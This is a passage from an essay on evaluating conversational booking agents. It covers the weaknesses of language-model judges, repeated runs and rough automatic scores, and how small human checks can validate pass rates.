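This would produce the whole reported gain even if the agent had not improved. Nothing in the paper suggests that the judge behaved this way, and clarifying questions may well help. But to rule it out, the researchers would have to check a sample of conversations from each version by hand. Measuring the judge's overall accuracy would not be enough, because its error rate might differ between the two versions.

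The five repeated runs also don't show whether the judge's verdicts are correct. Each run produces new conversations as well as new verdicts, so the spread between runs mixes variation in the agent, the simulated user and the judge. Asking the judge to score the same saved conversations five times would isolate its own inconsistency, but even if it were perfectly consistent, its verdicts could be wrong.

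Braggaar and colleagues describe research that casts doubt on whether judges assess what they are asked to assess. Hu and colleagues (2024) found that language models' ratings of fluency correlated more strongly with people's ratings of coherence than with people's ratings of fluency. More detailed definitions changed people's ratings but did not solve the problem. A judge of task success might likewise respond to how helpful the agent sounds. Braggaar and colleagues also say it is unclear how far results generalise when language models both run and evaluate the dialogue system.

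A judge's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. A judge that reads only the conversation can't detect a silent booking failure, and the supervisor judge in *GAUGE* missed an unchanged order even though it had access to the tool calls. Where a database exists, it is sensible to have a script verify the reservation and the language model check the answers given in conversation. *MAC* suggests combining its judge with fixed rules, but describes how to do so as an open problem.

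### The case for rough scores

Full validation is expensive. Deriu and colleagues describe human evaluation as costly and slow because researchers have to recruit and pay users, instruct them properly and prepare realistic tasks. They want an evaluation method to be automatic, repeatable, correlated with human judgments, and able to distinguish between systems and explain the differences. They conclude that no existing procedure meets all these requirements. Teams therefore have to release systems using evaluation methods that meet only some of them.

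Rough scores are also useful during development. A programmer checking whether a change broke the booking system needs an answer within minutes, and a fall from 80% to 40%, even on a flawed metric, is usually reason enough to investigate. In the ConvLab comparison, the same system came first in simulation and in human evaluation. Systems also change quickly, so a careful study of one generation may be little help in understanding the errors of the next. Bean and colleagues accept that not every benchmark can satisfy every item on their checklist, and ask designers to explain any they skip.

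These are good reasons to match the effort to the decision, but not to skip every test. Several of the most informative tests need few people or none. Running a do-nothing agent takes almost no work. The team can also score saved conversations with a second script, or with the original script after putting wrong dates into the records.

Human checks can also be small. If reviewers read 50 randomly chosen passing conversations and find that all of them succeeded, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of its passes are false. Braggaar and colleagues point out that once researchers have shown that an automatic metric agrees well with human ratings in a domain, a large project can rely on it where repeated human evaluation isn't feasible. One validation can then serve many experiments, although the team should repeat it when the system changes substantially.

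Rough scores are least reliable for choosing between two similar systems, which is what researchers most often want to use them for. The supervisor judge in *GAUGE*, for example, was dependable only when the agents' success rates were far apart. That is good enough for finding broken builds, but a team that wants to publish a two-point improvement needs a second implementation and a sample of conversations that people have checked. If the team plans to use the score as a training reward, it should also have reviewers read passing conversations from the trained system, because checks on the untrained system can't show what training has changed.
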